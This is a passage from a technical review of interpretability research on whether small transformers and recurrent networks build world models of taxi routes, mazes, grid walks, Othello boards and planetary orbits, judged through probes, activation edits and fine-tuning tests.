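|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
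| Next intersection correct, street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

On the fourth measure, the shortest-path models do only somewhat better than always guessing the most common set of legal turns, which would score 9.6%. Their compasses, however, work nearly as well as the random-walk model's. Networks that head towards the destination along familiar streets would produce good routes on ordinary trips and fail after a detour, as these two models did.

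The low scores are partly due to the averaging method. On the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, close to the 91% that Vafa and colleagues reported, compared with 53.9% for the averages. But shifting the activations along the probe's directions redirected the taxi in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averages and 2.5% with no edit. Much of the information about position in this model therefore has little effect on its turns.

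A similar divide appears on a much smaller scale. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained transformers on four-by-four grids whose squares had new random names in every sequence. One model learned to continue random walks. Others received a walk and had to give the shortest path between two of its squares. The researchers then erased the activations for all past directions, such as NORTH, at one layer at a time. The random-walk model almost always failed to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps when the directions were erased at early layers, but always succeeded when they were erased at layer 8 or later. By then it had combined the directions into a position and no longer needed them. The shortest-path models recovered only gradually and still needed the directions in late layers. They were also trained on a different task, so the random walks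 may not explain the whole difference.

### Mazes described in the prompt

The taxi model can store Manhattan's streets in its parameters because they are the same on every ride. A maze solver gets a new maze each time, so it has to build any representation of the maze from the prompt.

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave transformers with fewer than 10 million parameters a maze as a list of connected squares in random order, followed by a start and a target. The models had to write out the path. On new six-by-six mazes, 99.2% of the best model's paths ended at the target, but only 84.0% avoided going through walls. On seven-by-seven mazes, which were larger than the dense mazes it had trained on, the figures were 98.4% and 29.7%. At least two-thirds of the paths on these larger mazes therefore reached the target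 by going through a wall, so, as with the taxi's compass, the model could head for the goal without following the map.

Linear probes could nevertheless reconstruct the maze from a single vector, taken at the token that marks the start of the path. They classified over 90% of possible walls correctly, though this includes the outer walls, which are always present and so easy to predict. During training, the probes improved most when the model's own performance improved most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence that the model uses the representation, because they did not edit the representation.

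A model doesn't need an internal map that probes can read to solve mazes, since some of the other maze models did well without one. A network can instead look up a square's exits in the prompt when it needs them. In a model trained only on mazes without forks, the probes found no clear map, but one attention head attended mainly to squares reachable in one step and not to neighbours behind walls.

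In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) made the missing edits to two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In each model's first layer, some attention heads copied the two squares of each connection to the semicolon after it in the prompt.

Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find out what information the semicolon activations contained. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It suits superposition because the dictionary can hold more features than the vector has dimensions. Terry had one feature for each possible connection. Stan combined a specific feature for each connection with a general feature shared across connections. Spies and colleagues suggest that this is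 why earlier attempts to edit such models with a single probe direction had failed.

Switching on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze could make the model route through the new opening. This worked in 35% of cases in Stan. Switching a feature off to close an opening was generally less effective, and never worked in Stan. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the closing test started from mazes with one more connection than usual. Stan's learned position vectors didn't cover such long prompts, so it failed on them even without an edit.

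Stan could therefore sometimes use an extra connection added to its activations, but not one added to its prompt. As with the taxi network, poor results on unfamiliar inputs hid a representation that the model could still use. Building this representation is easier than learning the layout of Manhattan from directions or an Othello board from moves, because the prompt states every connection and the model only has to collect them.

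### Two standards for a world model

Vafa and colleagues judge a model by whether it allows the right continuations after every history. The random-walk model makes illegal turns, so it fails this test regardless of what is found inside it. They also concluded from the reconstructed map that the model's underlying map was incoherent, but the internal evidence now counts heavily against that conclusion.

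The taxi network's position code meets the 2025 definition by Li and colleagues, which concerns a network's activations and how they affect its output. The definition doesn't require a model to represent what actions do, so a network that tracked intersections without representing any streets could pass. Beckmann and colleagues went further and tested for streets as well.

Li and colleagues also allow for a local world model, which explains a network's output only for some states of the world. This describes the taxi network well. Its position code reliably guides its turns on trips like those in training but fails late in long trips. However, researchers could excuse any failure by deciding afterwards that it fell outside the model's scope, so calling a model "local" is only informative if they say in advance where it should work.

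Beckmann and colleagues prefer to ask how well a network represents the map, tracks its position and uses both to choose a turn, rather than whether it has a world model. These questions are more useful for fixing a network, because a street missing from its map needs a different remedy from losing track of its position. The researchers suggest that training on more positions far from the destination might help with tracking.

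Internal measurements can't replace tests of behaviour, though. On the long trips, a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with 99% accuracy, yet 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. Averaging over steps hides rare mistakes in a probe's score just as it does in next-token accuracy, and losing track of the position once can ruin a ride.

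## Walks on lines and grids: which states a model merges

Early in training, the smaller taxi network got the legal turns right at nearly every intersection but reliably distinguished few intersections from one another. Walks on a line or a small grid are simple enough that researchers can calculate which states a next-token predictor needs to distinguish, then check whether trained networks distinguish them.

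### What the loss rewards on a line

In a variant of the five-room corridor, a third token, S, means staying put. The walker chooses at random among the legal tokens. In rooms 2, 3 and 4, each token has probability 1/3. In room 1, S and R each have probability 1/2, as do S and L in room 5. To predict a single step, a network only needs the next-token partition, which groups the rooms into room 1, rooms 2 to 4, and room 5.

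Predicting the step after that can require more information. Suppose a network treats rooms 2 and 3 as one state, and the walker then goes left. Only a walker who was in room 3 can go left again. If the two rooms were equally likely, the network's best prediction is the average of the two distributions, which gives 1/6 to L and 5/12 each to S and R. Its average loss is then 0.19 bits higher than if it had kept the rooms separate. If the walker stays put or goes right instead, the merger does not yet increase the loss. Merging the rooms therefore adds no loss on the first step and an average of 0.06 bits on the second.

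Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a general version of this. Let $W$ be the true state, $C$ the context in which the model makes a prediction, and $Y$ the next token. An encoding sorts the states into cells, and the model knows only which cell it is in. The lowest loss it can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,W)+\mathbb{E}_{C}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\,\mathrm{JS}_x(C)\Big].$$

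The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the exact state is known. In the second, $\pi_x$ is the probability of cell $x$, and $\mathrm{JS}_x$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average extra loss from predicting with the cell's mean distribution instead of each state's own. The second term is zero if and only if states in the same cell have the same next-token distribution in essentially every training context.

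For rooms 2 and 3, the state is the room at some moment and the context is the steps taken since. The context L separates them, so a model can lower its loss by telling them apart if the training walks continue for at least two more steps. If every walk ended after one more step, merging the three middle rooms would not increase the loss. This resembles the Myhill–Nerode condition, except that differences in probability count as well as differences in legality, and only continuations that occur in training matter.

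Dalla Riva also considers a learner that pays a price $\beta$ for each bit of information its encoding keeps. Splitting a cell into parts with shares $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ then pays off only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{C}[\mathrm{JS}_\lambda]>\beta\,h(\lambda),$$

where $h(\lambda)$ is the entropy of the split. Two equally likely rooms have $h=1$ bit, so with one further step as context, the learner would separate rooms 2 and 3 only if $\beta$ were below 0.06. Distinctions that rarely affect predictions are the first to go. Ordinary training has no explicit price of this kind, though, and the theorem describes the best achievable loss, which gradient descent may not reach.

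An experiment with Lisp code illustrates how much the training contexts matter. Dalla Riva trained small transformers on the code, varied how much of it contained brackets, and tested whether each model predicted real code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets predicted both about equally well (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when 10% of the code had brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it did.

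### Keeping the distinction somewhere

The theorem covers the distinctions in a model's predictions but not where the network stores them. A recurrent network passes a fixed-size memory from each token to the next and can't reread earlier tokens, so that memory must distinguish rooms 2 and 3. A transformer can reread the earlier moves and work out the room when needed.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second token is always C, so a transformer can produce the same final vector after A as after B, and still predict the third token perfectly by looking back at the first. It then reaches the lowest possible loss, even though its final vector after the first token doesn't determine the rest of the sequence. Teoh and colleagues argue more generally that next-token training doesn't force a transformer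 to summarise the past at every step, because attention can look up any past token.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such summaries in trained transformers. Their sequences came from generators with three to five hidden states. Since an observer can't always tell which state the generator is in, the best predictor tracks a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. After seeing token $x$, it updates the row of probabilities $\eta$ to

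$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of producing $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. In the corridor, where the walker always starts in room 1, the belief state is the current room.

For one generator with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's last layer reproduced this pattern, including on inputs not used to fit the map. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the pattern wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

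A second generator produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't affect the odds of the second, but a predictor needs to remember the first to get the third right. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. The transformer's layers together represented all of these states well, though no single layer did. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-token predictions.

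So the transformer kept distinctions that don't affect the next token, but largely lost them before its output, as in the ACA example. An older theorem shows that a recurrent network can reach the lowest loss only if it retains all the past information that helps predict future tokens. For transformers, Shai and colleagues only conjecture that the layers must jointly hold this information at every position. They also didn't edit the belief states, so their results don't show how the network used them.

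Pre-caching is one reason a transformer might store something with no immediate use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the term in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* and contrasted it with "breadcrumbs", where the features that help now happen to be the ones that help later. To separate the two, they trained models while blocking the signal from later losses to earlier positions. They found clear pre-caching on a synthetic task. Language models fitted the breadcrumbs account better, though pre-caching increased with model size.

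Rofin and colleagues used the same method on a task where pre-caching proved essential. The first half of each sequence is random. The second half repeats whichever tokens most often followed the letter A in the first half. Marking the tokens that come after an A doesn't help predict the first half, but two-layer transformers need those marks to predict the second. Without the signal from later losses, the transformers never learned the task.

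### A walker with a deadline

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies a richer world, where an exact formula gives the best predictions. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid and moves left, right, up or down. It must reach a given endpoint after exactly 20 steps, and every route that does so is equally likely. The networks learn to predict moves from at most the first eight steps.

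The walker's position and the time determine the probabilities of everything that follows. If the endpoint is the origin, let $u=x+y$ and $v=x-y$, and let $\tau$ be the number of steps left. Each move changes both $u$ and $v$ by $+1$ or $-1$, and its probability is

$$P(\Delta u,\Delta v)=\frac14\left(1-\frac{u\,\Delta u}{\tau}\right)\left(1-\frac{v\,\Delta v}{\tau}\right).$$

A walker four squares to the right of the origin with 16 steps remaining goes left with probability 39%, right with probability 14%, and up or down with probability 23% each. With 12 steps remaining, the probability of going left rises to 44%.

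But predicting the next move doesn't always require the full state. At the origin, all four moves are 25% likely no matter how much time is left. Another version of the task places obstacles at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(\pm3,0)$, so at $(-2,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ the walker can only go up or down, with equal probability, even though only $(0,0)$ is the endpoint. A third version has two possible endpoints.

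Transformers with one or two layers reached the lowest possible loss on all three versions. Just after the first attention step, their activations were close to a linear function of $x/t$, $y/t$ and $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps taken. These three values explained 86% to 99% of the variance. The activations still separated the three squares with identical next moves.

The attention head computes these numbers by averaging over all the moves so far with nearly equal weight. Opposite moves have opposite vectors, so a step left cancels a step right, and the average gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. Averaging discards the order of the moves, which doesn't matter for the future.

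This also suggests why the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next move. Averaging is a simple way to compute the position, and the network would need extra machinery to identify which positions it could safely merge. That machinery comes later, in the MLP, the component after attention. Right after attention, networks trained on different versions had nearly the same representations, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 between the best-trained ones. The MLP then turned these representations into predictions for each version, and the similarity dropped sharply.

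The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same loss. Linear probes could read position and time from these networks too, but both were mixed with other information instead of being represented in a separate stage. How a network arranges its world model therefore depends on its architecture, even when its predictions are equally good.

The grid is a very easy test, though. As in the corridor, the walker's position is a linear function of the raw moves, so a probe that finds it proves little. There are also at most 65,536 sequences of eight moves, and the study didn't test how the networks handle unfamiliar walks.

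### Fine-tuning on random labels

Even if a network represents the state, it may not rely on it when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations. It fine-tunes a network on very small datasets and examines how the network generalises:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
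2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on 100 sequences, each labelled according to the state it leads to.
3. Record the copy's predictions on other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

If the network generalises by state, two sequences that lead to the same state should get the same prediction from every copy. Sequences that lead to different states should often get different predictions. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are

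$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')],$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')].$$

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs in different states, much like the earlier compression and distinction tests. Because two different states get the same random label half the time, Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

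Five kinds of network were pretrained on random walks of 100 steps along a line, using the same three tokens as the corridor. RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models. All four carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. With five rooms, every network's top prediction was always legal. This is no evidence of a world model, because S is legal in every room and a network could always predict it without tracking its position.

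With only two rooms, the scores were high. They fell as the number of rooms grew to five, and the transformer consistently did worst. The table shows the scores with five rooms, and for the same test on Othello. The first number in each cell is for an untrained network and the second for a pretrained one:

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
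| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, pretraining improved both scores for every network except the transformer, which became more consistent within rooms but slightly worse at telling rooms apart. This fits the theory, since only the other four networks have to keep the room in memory. Another reason may be how transformers count. If they average their moves as the grid walkers did, the difference between neighbouring rooms shrinks as the walk gets longer, to only 0.01 after 100 steps.

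### Othello boards under fine-tuning

In ordinary Othello games, two sequences that reach the same board nearly always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by comparing lists of moves. To rule this out, Vafa and colleagues chose one board that many ten-move openings lead to, used all 210 orderings of moves that reach it, and compared the boards along the way.

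The pretrained networks played legal moves 99.2% to 99.9% of the time, but pretraining lowered D-IB for every architecture. It also didn't raise the transformer's R-IB, so by these measures the pretrained transformer was further from using the board than one with random parameters.

But a high D-IB can simply mean that a network's predictions are erratic. The untrained RNN scored 0.99 because its predictions for any two sequences were almost unrelated, even when both led to the same board, as its R-IB of 0.23 shows. The scores also depend heavily on how many examples the network gets, so it is hard to treat either as a fixed property of the network. The pretrained transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB with 10 examples, but 0.58 and 0.85 with 500.

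Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks to predict three real properties of the board after every move: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. Here pretraining helped every architecture on all three tasks. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second, and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third.

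The researchers argue that networks with better probe scores transfer better, citing correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on the three tasks and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). But they omit the signs of these correlations. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives nearly the same sizes, and all three are negative. Networks with higher ratios tended to transfer worse, largely because the untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio and poor accuracy. The transfer results are still good evidence that pretraining taught the networks something useful about the board, but they don't support using the probe to predict transfer.

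### Testing for the next-token partition

If the networks don't generalise by state, they may generalise by which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues first tested this by fine-tuning Othello networks to output the whole board. Many of the predicted boards were wrong, but their legal moves often matched those of the true board exactly. The Mamba models in particular often got the full board wrong, but usually got enough of it right to determine the legal moves.

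This is suggestive, but random errors would also sometimes leave the legal moves unchanged. Comparing the networks' errors with random ones would make the argument stronger. Rofin and colleagues found that probes read irrelevant squares less accurately, which makes it more likely that the errors do favour those squares.

The second test splits D-IB into two scores. The first covers pairs of different states with the same legal next tokens, such as rooms 2 and 3, and the second covers pairs with different legal next tokens, such as rooms 1 and 2. A network that grouped states only by their legal next tokens would score close to 0 on the first and close to 1 on the second.

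| Network | Line, same legal moves | Line, different legal moves | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network leaned towards the next-token partition, separating states with the same legal moves less well than other states. Vafa and colleagues report that all the gaps are statistically significant. But no network came close to merging states with the same legal moves completely. On the line, the transformer still scored 0.63 on pairs of such states, only slightly below its score on the other pairs.

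On the line, distance could also explain the gap. The three middle rooms are 1.3 rooms apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 rooms apart. A network that represents position slightly imprecisely would confuse neighbouring rooms most often and produce the same pattern. Comparing rooms 1 and 2 with rooms 2 and 3 would separate the two explanations, because both pairs are one step apart but only rooms 1 and 2 differ in legal moves.

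The partial merging is compatible with the full states found in the grid and belief-state transformers. Both networks held more detail in their earlier computation than they passed on to their output. Fine-tuning usually attaches the new output to the last layer, where next-token training has reshaped the state into a prediction. With only 100 random labels, the quickest solution may be to reuse that layer's representation as it is. The larger transfer tasks give the network more opportunity to learn to carry the rest of the board through to the last layer, which may be why it did so much better on them.

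## Planetary orbits: accurate positions without Newton's law

Rooms, boards and street corners are discrete states. A planet's state consists of continuous quantities: its position and velocity, and the masses that determine how gravity will change them. Two famous accounts predict its path. Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force,

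$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Kepler's account covers only orbits. Newton's also covers cannonballs, tides and satellite launches, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. A network that predicts orbits accurately might have learned either account, or neither.

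### Simulated solar systems

In the 2025 paper that introduced the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets around a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses. They based the orbits' shapes on those of known planets around other stars and left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations of the bodies' $x$ and $y$ coordinates, taken a week apart in half the sequences and six months apart in the rest.

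The researchers turned coordinates into tokens by dividing each axis into 7,000 bins. The axes run from −50 to 50 AU (1 AU is the Earth's distance from the sun), so each bin is about 2 million kilometres wide. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer for 25 passes through the resulting 20 billion tokens. They also tried continuous coordinates with a squared-error loss, but the bins worked better.

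On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. A high $R^2$ is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Judging by the published errors, a rule that repeats the planet's last position would score above 0.998. Compared with that rule, the transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

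### Fine-tuning the model to predict forces

The model did poorly on the inductive bias probe. After fine-tuning on small datasets, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then ran a more concrete test by fine-tuning the model to predict the force itself.

They began with the solar system's eight planets, giving the model the true force vector at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law its predictions followed. The search could combine $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, which is more than enough to write Newton's law.

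The researchers ran the search on five random samples of 1,000 predictions, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos\left(\sin\left(\frac{0.48}{m_1}\right)\right)$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin\left(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\right)$ |
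| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

A control method predicted each force from the two labelled examples with the most similar true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, and a network with fixed parameters computes a single function. It seems more likely that no short formula fits its predictions, so the search returned a different poor fit each time. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. With masses measured in solar masses, the one for Galaxy 2 always comes to about 0.54, because the simulated planets weigh at most a thousandth of a solar mass.

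The test of force sizes also has a problem, because even a model that applied Newton's laws perfectly couldn't work out the size of the force from the positions. A planet's acceleration is $Gm_2/r^2$ whatever its own mass $m_1$, so in these simulations its path reveals almost nothing about $m_1$. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but the network still had to memorise a scale for each system, whereas the control received the masses.

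Two other results show that the missing masses can't fully explain the model's failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length one, which removes the planet's mass from the problem, and the model still did badly. They also pretrained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move noticeably, so their paths reveal their masses. The search on this model's predictions gave $F\propto m_1e^{-r}$, which falls with distance but is still wrong.

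### Language models given ten forces

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models whose training data presumably included many descriptions of Newton's law: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, along with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. They labeled the force values "outcomes" in the prompt and never mentioned force. Across five solar systems, most predictions were poor. Symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law from any of the models, though the formulas it found were simpler than the transformer's.

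Within one system the force is a constant divided by $r^2$, so a solver who guesses what the numbers represent can work out the force at every other point from a single labelled one. The test therefore measures whether a model knows the law, makes that guess, and carries out hundreds of calculations correctly. The three models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones would do.

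### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that it destroyed knowledge the orbit model already had. They repeated the experiment, but left the pretrained transformer unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. These are the results on 50 test sets unlike the training data:

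| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The gap between the first two rows suggests that the network had computed something related to force, since the same kind of probe did much worse on the network's input. After full fine-tuning, individual neurons in the later layers also tracked the planet's speed and distance from the sun less closely. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the solar-system test, which has only one sun, but it fits the larger test less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew a new star mass for each system in that test.

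However, the network doesn't seem to contain Newton's law in a clean form. The best formula that symbolic regression found from the probe's readings was $0.1/r^2$ plus a leftover sine term. In the two simpler formulas that Internò and colleagues list, the force grows with distance, at least near the sun. An average error of 25% is also large for such a simple law.

The two groups partly answer different questions. A probe can show that the activations contain information about force, while fine-tuning shows whether the network readily uses that information to learn a new task from few examples. Similarly, a probe could read the shortest-path taxi model's position far more often than edits to that position changed its turns. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. On a simulated supernova, where the pretrained networks predicted badly and probes found almost nothing, full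 fine-tuning reached a correlation of 0.71, presumably by learning the task from scratch.

### What binning does to nearby positions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how Vafa and colleagues prepared their data. Before training, each bin gets a random vector of 768 numbers. Bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours in space, but their vectors are no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn which bins are close together.

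In next-token training, the loss depends only on the probability the network gave the correct bin, so it is the same whether the rest of the probability went to neighbouring bins or to bins 50 AU away. The network can therefore learn which bins are close together only indirectly, from which bins tend to follow which.

Liu and colleagues tested how much the published model had learned by fitting a linear map from each bin's vector to its true coordinate. The $R^2$ was about 0.86 on both axes. If every bin counts equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When they plotted a circular orbit using these learned coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

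They then measured what a good map requires, using a much simpler task. They trained two-layer transformers on sine waves, $x(t)=A\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$, cut into $V$ bins. With $D$ training tokens, the error of the learned map followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}.$$

For example, 25,600 tokens and 128 bins give $1-R^2\approx 0.003$. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by $2^{1.33}\approx 2.5$. To bring it back down, the data must grow by a factor of

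$$2^{1.33/1.15}\approx 2.2,$$

to about 57,000 tokens. Finer bins therefore need slightly more than proportionally more data.

The formula comes from runs with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, and it can't be extended to the orbit model. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one in ten million, but the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues also found that progress slowed markedly in larger runs of up to 100 million tokens. So a shortage of data, as measured by this formula, doesn't explain the orbit model's poor map.

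Lengthening the bins' vectors beyond about eight numbers barely helped. Using fewer bins helped a great deal but limits how precise the predictions can be. If Vafa and colleagues had used 128 bins, each would have been 0.8 AU wide, nearly the distance from the Earth to the sun.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal-breaker, because a network can't compute a force that depends on distance without representing where things are. But their evidence covers only the vectors at the network's input.

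The network predicts positions far more precisely than 11 AU, so it must hold finer information about them in some form. Internò and colleagues' probe also recovered much of the force from a later layer. The poor map probably makes Newton's law harder to learn, but it doesn't prevent the network from learning it.

### Predicting coordinates instead of tokens

The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates themselves instead of bins, so that nearby positions start out similar. The network then outputs a position, and training minimises its squared distance from the true one. This is continuous regression, whereas the other models so far were trained on next-token classification. All of Liu and colleagues' results on force and ellipse codes come from regression models, so they don't show that a next-token predictor would learn the same codes.

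Vafa and colleagues had found that regression worked worse, and Liu and colleagues explain why. In a rollout, a regression model's small errors feed into its next input and grow, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Bins limit this drift because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of positions.

The fix was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact:

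$$L=\sum_i\lVert r_{i+1}-f(r_i+\sigma\epsilon_i,\dots,r_0+\sigma\epsilon_0)\rVert^2.$$

Here $r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $f$ is the network, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The network learns to predict well from slightly wrong inputs, like those it receives in a rollout. Liu and colleagues tested this on single planets orbiting a fixed sun. The models received 50 positions and generated the next 50. With the best noise level, regression beat classification with the best number of bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, classification beat regression when there was a lot of data, which is the situation Vafa and colleagues were in.

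### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with these repairs, a network that could look back over 100 positions did not develop a precise force code. Liu and colleagues suspected that it had too much history available. Newton's laws need only the present position and velocity, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. For a small time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{i+1}\approx 2r_i-r_{i-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,r_i}{\lVert r_i\rVert^3},$$

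where $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun.

They therefore trained networks with different context lengths, the number of past positions a network can use, and fitted linear probes for two sets of quantities. The Newtonian set was the size and components of the force. The Keplerian set was the length and width of the ellipse, together with the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the orbit's closest approach to the sun and is longer for more stretched orbits. These are the approximate $R^2$ scores at the best layer:

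| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. The networks with longer contexts also predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise, since an error in one position matters less when the network can fit a curve through many positions.

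With the sun's mass fixed, two positions and the time between them generally determine the whole ellipse, so the short-context and long-context networks both have the information for either description. The probes therefore show which description each network represents in an easily readable form.

Part of the force result may be trivial. By the equation above, the force vector is nearly a linear function of the last two positions and the next one when steps are small, so a linear probe could recover it from any network that represents its recent inputs and an accurate prediction. But this also applies to the long-context network, where the probe reached only 0.9. The approximation is poor when a planet is close to the sun, and the size of the force isn't a linear function of these positions. The short-context network therefore seems to represent the force more clearly than this linear relationship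 alone would allow.

A bigger weakness is that Liu and colleagues only read these codes and didn't edit them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that ordinary least-squares probes tend to pick directions along which a network's activations barely vary. Such a probe can be accurate, sometimes even on unfamiliar data, while editing the activations along its direction doesn't change the output. Penalising large probe weights fixes this if the researcher chooses the size of the penalty by how well the edits work.

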